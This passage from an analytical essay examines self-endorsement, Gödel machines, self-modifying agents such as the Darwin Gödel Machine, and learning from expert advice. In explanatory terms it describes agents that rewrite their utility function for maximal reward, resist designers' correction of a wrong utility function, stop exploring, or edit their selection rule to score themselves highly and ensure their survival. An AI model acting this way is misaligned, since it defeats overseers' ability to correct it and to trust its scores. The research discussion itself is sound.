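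Their second reason is closer to Lewis's argument about stable trust. They think a decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent", and they treat tiling as a condition of rationality. The condition is demanding enough that causal decision theory fails it in Newcomb's problem, but the mistaken weather forecaster meets it.

The other two reasons concern trust between people and machines. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system wants to know whether she would have cause to change its decisions. An AI system that trusted people in the same sense would not try to interfere when they decided to modify it or shut it down. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers where Demski is a mentor, he considers an agent's trust in itself the simpler case to start with.

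He has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. MATS describes a newer project on when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing AI progress. This is closer to the problem of a person with limited time who has to judge a system she can't fully predict. If trust still means only that she sees no reason to change the system, she could trust it because she is wrong about it, just as the forecaster is wrong about the weather.

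## Does the power to rewrite itself improve a limited reasoner?

A more hopeful argument for self-endorsement is that a reasoner might find and correct its own mistakes. Suppose it can change any part of itself, adopts every apparent improvement it finds, and stops only when no change looks better. At that point it endorses itself. It has removed every fault it could find, so its final procedure should be good even if the one it started with was poor.

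This argument requires the reasoner to become stable by removing its faults. But a crystal gazer who could rewrite himself would stop at once, because no change looks better to him. The argument also assumes that changes that look better usually are better, but in the invented table at the start, a user of B did worse by switching to A. The changes must also end, but in the changeable valley, the crude forms of induction and reverse induction kept recommending each other. Finally, a faulty reasoner has to search for good changes with the same faculties it is trying to repair.

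### Changing only after a proof

A program can avoid changes that only look better by requiring a proof before every rewrite. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, works this way. *Gödel Machines* describes an initial program in which one part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, while a proof searcher runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which can count the resources computation uses as well as future rewards.

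A rewrite happens in three steps:

1. The searcher produces some new code and a proof about it.
2. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It must state that running the new code at a certain time has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then runs the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

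Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite is "globally optimal". This means only that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else, not that the new program is the best possible. Waiting means leaving the program as it is and continuing to search, so the value of waiting already includes any better rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting were better, the machine could not prove that switching is.

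Suppose the current program would score 10 and the searcher has found new code that would score 20 (these scores are invented). If the old searcher would find code that scores 100 tomorrow, and the new code would never find it, the machine should wait. If the old searcher would need a thousand years to find it, switching to the code that scores 20 is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. "Optimal" is therefore relative to:

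- the axioms, which determine what the machine can prove about its hardware and environment
- the utility function, which determines what counts as better
- the search order, which determines what the machine would find by waiting

The axioms also have to be true, since consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. With a false axiom about the weather, the machine could prove that it should copy the mistaken forecaster.

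The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a suitable proof. Such a machine makes no bad rewrites because it makes none at all, and it keeps running its initial program however bad that program is. Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions no suitable proof exists, and that a machine with limited resources must ignore improvements it can't prove in the available time and memory. (The Löbian obstacle makes it even harder to approve a rewrite that relies on later proofs.) He replies that humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This is less convincing when a proof exists but is too long to find, because people often adopt a better method after trying it on a few cases, without proving anything.

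The search could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs small programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 64 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 64^20, or roughly 10^36. He proves that the search is optimal up to a constant factor, but in this example the factor is about 10^36. Russell and Subramanian also allowed for a faster machine, but with a much smaller speed-up than this. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can rewrite its searcher too, and that some speed-ups, such as making a subroutine run twice as fast, may be easy to prove useful. However, the slow initial searcher still has to find the first of those proofs.

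### How an agent values its future self

A Gödel machine judges every rewrite by its present utility function, so it would not replace that function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing, though other designs would. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step.

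Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible value. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have at that time.
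- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its changes would not affect how it acts.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose the agent now wins 60% of its games, and a version that is satisfied with everything would win 10%. With these invented figures, each kind of agent would expect the following average value per game:

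| | Keep the utility function | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that it estimates no policy to be better than making this change at every step. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident.

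Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then whatever policies it changes to, its later actions will be as good as those it would have taken under its original policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities depend only on what happens in the world, not on whether it has rewritten itself.

So the power to rewrite itself neither harms nor helps a perfectly rational agent of this kind, since its policy is already optimal by its own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's beliefs and original utility function, so the theorem holds even if both are badly wrong. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

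Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility even though it can reveal mistaken beliefs.

### Four kinds of imperfection

Everitt and colleagues' agent always takes the action that its own beliefs recommend. A limited reasoner will sometimes miscalculate. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, work out how much an agent could lose through each of four imperfections:

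- An imperfect optimiser chooses actions whose total expected value is up to ε below the best available.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ignorant agent (in a different sense from Everitt's) has probabilities for what it will observe next that are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent gives too little weight to later rewards.

Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for every step it has to wait, so the most it can get in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The next table gives the bounds on the loss and an invented example of each, using a maximum of 100.

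| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example | Loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimiser | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ), at step t | ε = 1 | 1 at first, 2.7 after 100 steps, 10 after 230, 100 after 460 |
| Misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.001 | 18 |
| Impatient | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*) | uses 0.98 instead of 0.99 | 42 |

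In the last row, γ* is the correct discount factor, and k is the number of steps after which the agent gives a reward half its original weight. Each loss is how far what the agent can expect from a given step onward falls short of the best it could have expected from that step. Only the imperfect optimiser's bound grows with time, rising exponentially until it reaches the largest possible loss.

It grows because the agent's tolerance for error applies to total value measured at step 1, where a loss at step t counts only γ^(t−1) times as much. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that will act perfectly for 459 steps and then earn nothing. The loss measured at step 1 is 100 × 0.99^459, or about 0.99, which is within a tolerance of 1. Tětek and colleagues show that their bound is nearly exact by using a similar chain of policies, in which each policy hands over to the next. All the policies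 act well until a certain step and as badly as possible after it.

An agent that stays within ε of the best in every situation will still do so at step 460 if it cannot rewrite itself, but if it can, it may have replaced its careful policy by then. An agent that can rewrite itself can also accept a successor that fails only in rare circumstances. If a situation has a 1% chance of arising and the successor would lose 99 units in it, the expected loss is again 0.99.

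The other three kinds of agent always choose what is best according to their slightly wrong knowledge. They never adopt a successor that they rate below themselves, so each successor acts on the same knowledge and has the same limit on its losses. For misaligned and ignorant agents, Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that misjudges the value of every policy by at most δ loses at most 2δ. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in Russell and Subramanian's result on learning from examples.

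A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the ignorant agent's probabilities are wrong by 1% instead of 0.1%, the bound is 99.5 out of 100. Suppose a factory machine earns 1 unit per step until it breaks. One setting never breaks it, and another has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent thinks both have a 1% chance, so it is indifferent between them. If the agent picks the risky setting, it can expect to earn only about a third of what the safe one would earn. The agent endorses itself throughout, and nothing in these theorems leads it to correct its mistake.

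These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every imperfect optimiser will do so badly. The growing loss matters only to someone who cares about later steps more than the discount factor implies. The agent never loses more than ε by its own standard at the start. But Tětek and colleagues think designers will often use discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and in those cases the growing loss is real. A more short-sighted agent also gets worse sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance still at 1% of the maximum, the bound reaches a total loss after about 44 steps instead of 460.

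Their agent does not know how imperfect it is. They ask whether an agent that did know would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they point out that it would make the same kinds of error when reasoning about its own errors.

Small errors can also add up without any discounting. If each redesign keeps 99% of a reasoner's competence (an invented figure), about 37% is left after 100 redesigns. If half the redesigns instead raise its competence by 1% and half lower it by 1%, it ends up almost where it began. If it could reject every harmful redesign, the 50 good ones would bring it to 164% of its original competence. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the reasoner can tell good changes from bad ones.

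### Testing in place of proof

Schmidhuber had already built learning programs that undid changes to themselves unless rewards then came faster. He regarded proof as more powerful because a machine generally has only one lifetime, and properly testing one way of behaving could take all of it. Builders of recent systems avoid this problem by choosing tasks that an agent can retry from the same starting point, usually writing software.

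The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example. In the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built, each agent combines a language model with a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The model never changes, but the agents can edit the program. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
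2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the resulting child on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts at a task before choosing one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

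Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores for these versions come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

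When the first agent made all the edits, the editor stayed the same throughout. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half the improvement therefore needed only many attempts and a way to test them. The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence that agents also became better at improving themselves. The difference seems too large to be luck, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

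The version that always builds on its latest working self is closest to the hopeful argument, because it is a single reasoner that repeatedly rewrites itself. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It is not an exact test of the argument, because it kept any change that left the agent able to edit code, even if the score didn't go up. But a rule that each change must raise the score would have rejected two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, since both lowered the score at first.

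The tests are noisy. If an agent can solve half of all tasks, its score on a sample of 60 has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points, so one such test can't reliably detect an improvement of 1%. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours lucky agents. This probably helps explain why the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

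### Do good agents have good descendants?

Zhang and colleagues make the "key assumption" that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself. Sakana AI, where several of them worked, treats the results as showing this on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The assumption is plausible because changing the agent's program is a coding task, but deciding what to change may take a different skill.

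Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They measured how well the scores that guide the search in two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), predict an agent's long-term capacity for self-improvement. They based their measure of that capacity on the performance of the agent's descendants. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 on the two benchmarks. Even at 0.44, the guiding score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the descendants' performance.

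Their own system scores an agent by its whole family, dividing the number of tasks that the agent and all its descendants have passed by the number they have attempted. Suppose agent X passes 12 of 20 tasks and its three children pass 6 of 20 each, while agent Y passes 8 of 20 and its three children pass 12 of 20 each (invented figures). X's own pass rate is higher, at 60% against 40%. But X's family has passed 30 of 80 tasks (37.5%) and Y's has passed 44 of 80 (55%), so the system will usually select Y to make the next edit. The choice is partly random, so that families with few results also get a chance.

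This family score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term self-improvement. It has an obvious advantage because it includes results from descendants that already exist, and it isn't very informative about an agent that has none. The practical gain was more in computing time than in performance. The new system reached 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues had also used. The two earlier systems reached 53.3% and 50%. The new system's lead over second place was two tasks, but Wang and colleagues report that it used 2.38 times less computing time.

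They also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how good each agent's descendants would become could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that each edit uses one unit of the budget and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none of it. Schmidhuber's original machine had to find its proofs within the same limited lifetime as everything else it did. The theorem therefore leaves out the time spent on proofs, which is the constraint that matters most to a bounded reasoner. The system they built also has only estimates of how good the descendants would become.

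### Learning more from each failure

In both Gödel machines, the parent usually bases an edit on one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the parent compare its own attempts at several tasks, or look at how an agent from another family handled a task that the parent failed. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the parent's code, one of which is faulty. After a single failure, a parent that edits one of the ten at random has a one in ten chance of picking the faulty part. If the same fault also made it fail a second task, and the two tasks share only two parts, it can choose between those two, and the chance rises to one in two.

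This system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% using the same open language model throughout. When Liu and colleagues gave the resulting program to a different model, it scored 96.9%. The system reached 78.3% on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). These scores are far above those of the earlier systems, but the language models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better self-modification. The starting score of 50.8% was already higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score.

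These results strongly suggest that a limited reasoner can improve by rewriting itself. None of the systems has a proof that its changes are good, but all of them improved a great deal on tasks their designers could check.

### Which changes survive

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its two successors, agents propose changes, but tests and a fixed rule outside the agents determine which versions have offspring. None of these systems selects agents by self-endorsement, so an agent would gain nothing by rating itself or its rivals highly.

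The agents' proposals do give some evidence about their judgement. A parent that proposes a new feature is recommending the child with that feature over itself. In the full Darwin Gödel Machine, only 51.3% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code at a basic level, so nearly half were useless for further self-improvement. When the first agent made all the edits, only 32.5% of the children could still edit code. The agents became better at choosing and building successors, but even the improved agents would have done badly without a test to catch their failures.

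A test protects a system only against the faults it measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent worse in that respect while its score goes up. An agent could also fit itself to tests it has seen. AIDE², another system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

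*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two designs that let agents change more of the process, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the system can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot edit the rule that picks parents and maintains the archive, and Zhang and colleagues leave a version without this restriction to future work. An agent that could edit the rule might ensure its own survival by giving itself a high score, like the self-copying program that rated itself at 100. Its results on the coding tasks would stay the same, but they would no longer determine whether it survived.

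## Can track records identify a good procedure without its own endorsement?

An agent that sets its own score can survive no matter how badly it performs. A reasoner can avoid this by keeping the scores herself and ignoring how the candidate procedures rate themselves and each other. Computer scientists call this learning from expert advice. An "expert" can be a person, a program or a rule such as "tomorrow will be like today", and it doesn't have to be good. In each round, the experts make predictions, and the reasoner picks one to follow and then sees how well all of them did.

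### How Hedge works

The best-known method is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. With N experts, the learner does the following:

1. She gives every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, she picks an expert at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follows it.
3. When the results come in, she multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round, a number between 0 and 1.

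The constant η controls how fast the weights react. Her regret is her total loss minus that of the best single expert, judged afterwards. If she knows that there will be T rounds, she can set η to √(8 ln N / T), and then:

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N. Let L be her expected total loss and L* the best expert's total loss.

1. The sum can't be smaller than the best expert's own weight, which ends at e^(−ηL*).
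2. The sum shrinks quickly if the experts she is likely to pick do badly. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), it ends at no more than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
3. So e^(−ηL*) is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
4. The chosen η makes the last two terms equal, and they add up to √((T/2) ln N).

The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from. Suppose that in the valley where the weather usually stays the same, induction is wrong on 100 of 1,000 days and reverse induction on 900. The bound is √(500 × 0.693), or about 18.6, so the learner can expect at most about 119 errors. She can expect about 110 whether induction's errors are evenly spread or all come in the first 100 days, although in the second case she will be following reverse induction with a probability of 99.9% by the end of those 100 days. In the changeable valley,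 the same learner ends up following reverse induction and does just as well.

The bound holds even if the learner believes that reverse induction is far better, as long as she starts with equal weights. If she lets her opinion set the weights and gives induction a starting share of only 1%, the limit on her regret rises to about 48 (with η adjusted to suit), so she can expect at most about 148 errors. The updateless agent that was certain the weather would keep changing made 900. Even a very bad opinion adds only a limited number of errors, unless it gives the best expert no weight at all.

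### Using track records to justify induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to defend induction against Hume. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* (Pitts, 2023) sets out and criticises his argument. Schurz first shows mathematically that "meta-induction", the policy of following whichever prediction methods have the best records, does nearly as well as the best available method in every possible world, including worlds with genuine clairvoyants. He then argues from experience that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so anyone following meta-induction should use it.

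In his first step, Schurz avoids the circularity of Black's argument by recommending meta-induction as the best bet without predicting that any method will succeed. Reichenbach had defended induction similarly, but his guarantee applied only in the long run. Knowing that science will start to outperform fortune-telling in a million years would give us no reason to trust science now. Hedge's bound applies after any number of rounds, though it is weak at first. With two experts, it limits the average regret per round to 0.19 over 10 rounds and 0.019 over 1,000. With a million experts, the limit over 10 rounds is 0.83, which is almost no guarantee.

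A reverse inductor can accept the proof too. Over the next 1,000 days, she expects reverse induction to be right 90% of the time, so she expects Hedge to do slightly worse than her current method. But she can also work out that switching to Hedge would lead to fewer than 19 extra errors if she is right, and could prevent about 780 if she is wrong. This gives her a reason to use Hedge that doesn't depend on trusting induction first, though it doesn't refute her.

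Pitts is inclined to accept meta-induction as an answer to Hume, but he objects to Schurz's second step, which assumes that we all know induction has the best record. Schurz's ideal reasoner sees and remembers everything, but we rely on testimony for most of the past, and some of that testimony reports successful prophecies. Hardly anyone rejects induction altogether. The serious rival is induction with occasional exceptions. Billions of people accept some form of it and believe that the exceptions have a good record.

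People have used track records to argue for divination since antiquity. Herodotus tells how King Croesus tested seven oracles by having messengers ask, on the hundredth day after they left him, what he was doing at that moment. The priestess at Delphi correctly described a tortoise and a lamb boiling in a bronze cauldron. Croesus then consulted Delphi about attacking Persia, with disastrous results. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus later collected many of the oracle's successes, and the Stoics cited such records in defence of divination.

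Regret bounds do little to distinguish induction from a rival that rarely disagrees with it. Suppose a clairvoyant makes the same forecast as induction on 997 days out of 1,000, and on the other three the clairvoyant is right and induction is wrong. After the 1,000 days, Hedge gives the clairvoyant 56% of the weight and induction 44%. The difference of three errors is also well below the regret bound of 18.6, so the learner could do worse than both and still satisfy the bound.

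Gaps in the record cause a deeper problem, which Pitts takes from Arthur Burks. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 forecasts have no recorded result. In the other 500, induction was right 450 times and reverse induction 50 times. A reverse inductor who fills every gap by assuming that the weather changed will credit her own rule with 550 successes and induction with 450. The completed record favors her rule only because she used that rule to fill the gaps, so the rule is still endorsing itself.

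Schurz's recent work requires testimony to come from many independent witnesses and to concern repeatable events. Pitts replies that these criteria almost seem designed to exclude miracles, and that they are not part of the original argument. He thinks it is better to look for other traces that the reported events should have left. But deciding which traces to expect requires judging what is plausible, which brings back the prior opinions that the argument was meant to avoid. The objection is strong for ancient prophecies but weak for the weather in the valley, because anyone can write down each day's result.

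### The limits of a regret bound

Even with a perfect record, the learner only does about as well as the best expert on her list. Suppose the valley is steady for 1,000 days and changeable for the next 1,000. Induction is wrong 100 times and then 900 times, and reverse induction 900 times and then 100, so each makes 1,000 errors. Hedge guarantees at most 1,026 expected errors, which is no better than tossing a coin. The learner could add every rule that switches once from one method to the other. That makes 4,000 experts, and the best of them makes 200 errors. The bound on her expected errors beyond the best expert's rises from 26 to 91, so she can expect at most 291 in total.

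Adding experts raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number, but the learner has to run every expert in every round. A list of every program that fits in 8 megabytes would have about 2^67,000,000 members. The bound would become informative after about 23 million rounds, but no computer could run that many programs for even one round.

The bound still holds when the losses depend on what the learner did earlier, but low regret then no longer means that she chose well. Suppose she repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, against an opponent who copies her previous move. Whatever he does in a given round, she gets 1 more by defecting. If she uses Hedge, she therefore learns to defect, her opponent does the same, and she ends up with 1 per round.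 She would have received 2 per round by always cooperating. Her regret is low because it compares her payoffs with what she would have received by defecting against the moves he actually made, not the moves he would have made if she had behaved differently.

She also has to survive her mistakes. If one of two experts recommends eating a poisonous mushroom on the first day, Hedge has a 50% chance of following that advice. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so if death counts as a loss of 1, a regret of 18.6 is equivalent to more than 18 deaths. Finally, she needs to know how the experts she didn't follow would have done, which is easy to find out for weather forecasts but hard for a decision like whom to marry. Variants of Hedge need only the results of the chosen option, but they have to try the others at random, and their regret is larger.

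### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Hedge can't help with Savage's bet on a remote digit of π if no expert on the list has a sensible way to estimate the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the list of experts with every betting strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a probability of 70% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems each day.

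Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share every day. Once the prover has published a proof, each new share earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so the trader's profits grow without limit, although she risked only a fixed sum. In general, a trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of her holdings never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The possible values are those that the published theorems have not ruled out.

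A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some power of *n*, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this choice of limit as not crucial to the definition.

The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this criterion, whatever theory the prover uses. The program works roughly as follows:

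1. Each day, it takes a growing list of traders, limits each one's losses to a budget, and combines their trades into one large trade, with less weight on traders further down the list.
2. It searches for prices at which the combined trade can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there is a price in between at which she does neither.
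3. The combined trade therefore gains less than $1 over all days. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trade would too, so none can.

If digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the program's probability that a remote digit is a 7 will approach 10%. The program also comes to trust its later beliefs. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 95%, its current probability for that statement is at least about 95%. The theorem makes an exception for paradoxical sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so the program should not defer to that probability now.

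The theorem compares the reasoner's present beliefs with its future ones, not its method with rival methods, so this self-trust is not self-endorsement in Lewis's sense. Unlike the crystal gazer's faith in his ball, it follows from the fact that no trader can exploit the reasoner. If the reasoner kept expecting its future prices to be too high or too low, a trader could profit from the difference.

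The criterion guarantees very little by any particular date. A trader who profits for a million days and then stops has made only a finite profit, so a program that used reverse induction for its first million days could still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable formula gives, for each theorem, the time we must wait until its probability stays above, say, 99%. If we had one, we could use it to determine whether any given statement was provable, which no program can do in general. By contrast, the learner can calculate Hedge's bound before she starts. Garrabrant and colleagues' program also doesn't make decisions, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

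### Making procedures pay for their promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces an endless series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

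- On average, in the long run, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and in those tests the total shortfall between promises and rewards must grow without limit.

The first condition alone would allow an agent to choose badly as long as it expected little. The second prevents this, because a hypothesis that reliably delivers more than the agent expects would never fall short by enough to justify rejecting it.

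The main theorem is that an algorithm can meet both conditions for any set of hypotheses that a computer can list and run. The algorithm holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but never runs out.

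Suppose the agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 each day or follow a crystal gazer's tip, which always yields nothing. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and predicts 0.6. The other recommends the tip and predicts 1. With one of the allowances suggested in the paper, the second hypothesis gets 1/(4*n*) on day *n*. By day 7 it has saved enough to outbid the first, and it then loses all its savings. It next has enough to win on day 73, then on day 800, and then around day 8,800. The agent never stops testing it, but forgoes only 2.4 units of reward in total over the first four tests.

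A promise is a procedure's estimate of its own performance, like the score of 100 that the self-copying program gave itself. In Lewis's test, a procedure can give itself an arbitrarily high rating without penalty. In the auction, a hypothesis that promises too much loses its influence, and one that promises too little gets outbid. Self-assessments become useful evidence once someone checks them against results and penalizes the procedure for the difference.

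The agent can't be one of its own candidates. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit must exceed that limit. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis. The extra time can grow very slowly, but a reasoner who has only just enough time to run her best procedure can't also run the auction.

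Unlike Hedge, the theory uses only rewards the agent actually receives. This matters when the rewards depend on how the agent chooses. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, option A gives a reward of 0.25 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent picks A, and option B gives *p*/4 more than A.

| | Reward | What the other option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
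| Always pick B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises regret picks B and gets a third of the reward it could have had. An agent that satisfies the two conditions and doesn't choose at random will average at least 0.75 in the long run. More generally, if one option guarantees some reward and the agent's hypotheses can identify it efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

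Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantee for any particular round or for the first million rounds. It also requires the agent to test every hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, including one that recommends the poisonous mushroom. And it counts only the reward in the current round, so an agent could satisfy it while making all its later choices worse.

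### Does "winning" settle anything?

These theories all judge procedures by results. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researchers Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni object to the common advice to adopt whichever rules of rationality "win". They argue that the advice is nearly empty until someone defines winning, and that each definition either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or relies on further principles.

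If winning means never choosing a plan that is certain to do worse than another, a reasoner can win with almost any starting beliefs. If it means having done well in the past, she needs a reason to think that whatever made the procedure work is still operating. For example, someone may be good at judging people by instinct but bad at picking shares that way. She could check how accurate her beliefs about when a procedure will work have been, but then she would need a reason to trust that record too. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that she must eventually rely on principles she accepts for other reasons, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

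Part of this argument doesn't apply to regret bounds. The learner in the valley doesn't need to believe that the weather will go on as before, or that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. She is guaranteed to do almost as well overall as the better of the two rules even if the pattern changes halfway through, although in that case neither rule does well.

But someone still has to choose the list of experts and the measure of loss, and the winner can depend on that choice. Suppose one forecaster misses five storms and gives no false alarms, while another catches every storm and gives 30 false alarms. The first wins if all errors count equally. If a missed storm counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the second wins, with a loss of 30 against 50. The variant of Newcomb's problem shows that even achieving low regret and earning high reward can require opposite choices.

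Huber would not regard this as a defect. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, he argues that every rule of reasoning is justified only as a means to some end, just as "don't smoke" is good advice for someone who wants to avoid lung cancer. On this view, a sailor who cares mainly about storms is justified in counting them more heavily, even if that standard wouldn't suit someone with different aims.

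This answer works for a sailor because she finds out whether there was a storm. Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly concerned with people who want to improve the very long-term future. These people can't try again after an irreversible mistake, and they never observe the results they care about, so they have no losses to enter in step 3 of Hedge. Even if they could observe the results, a one-time decision would give them only a single round, and Hedge picks an expert at random in the first round.
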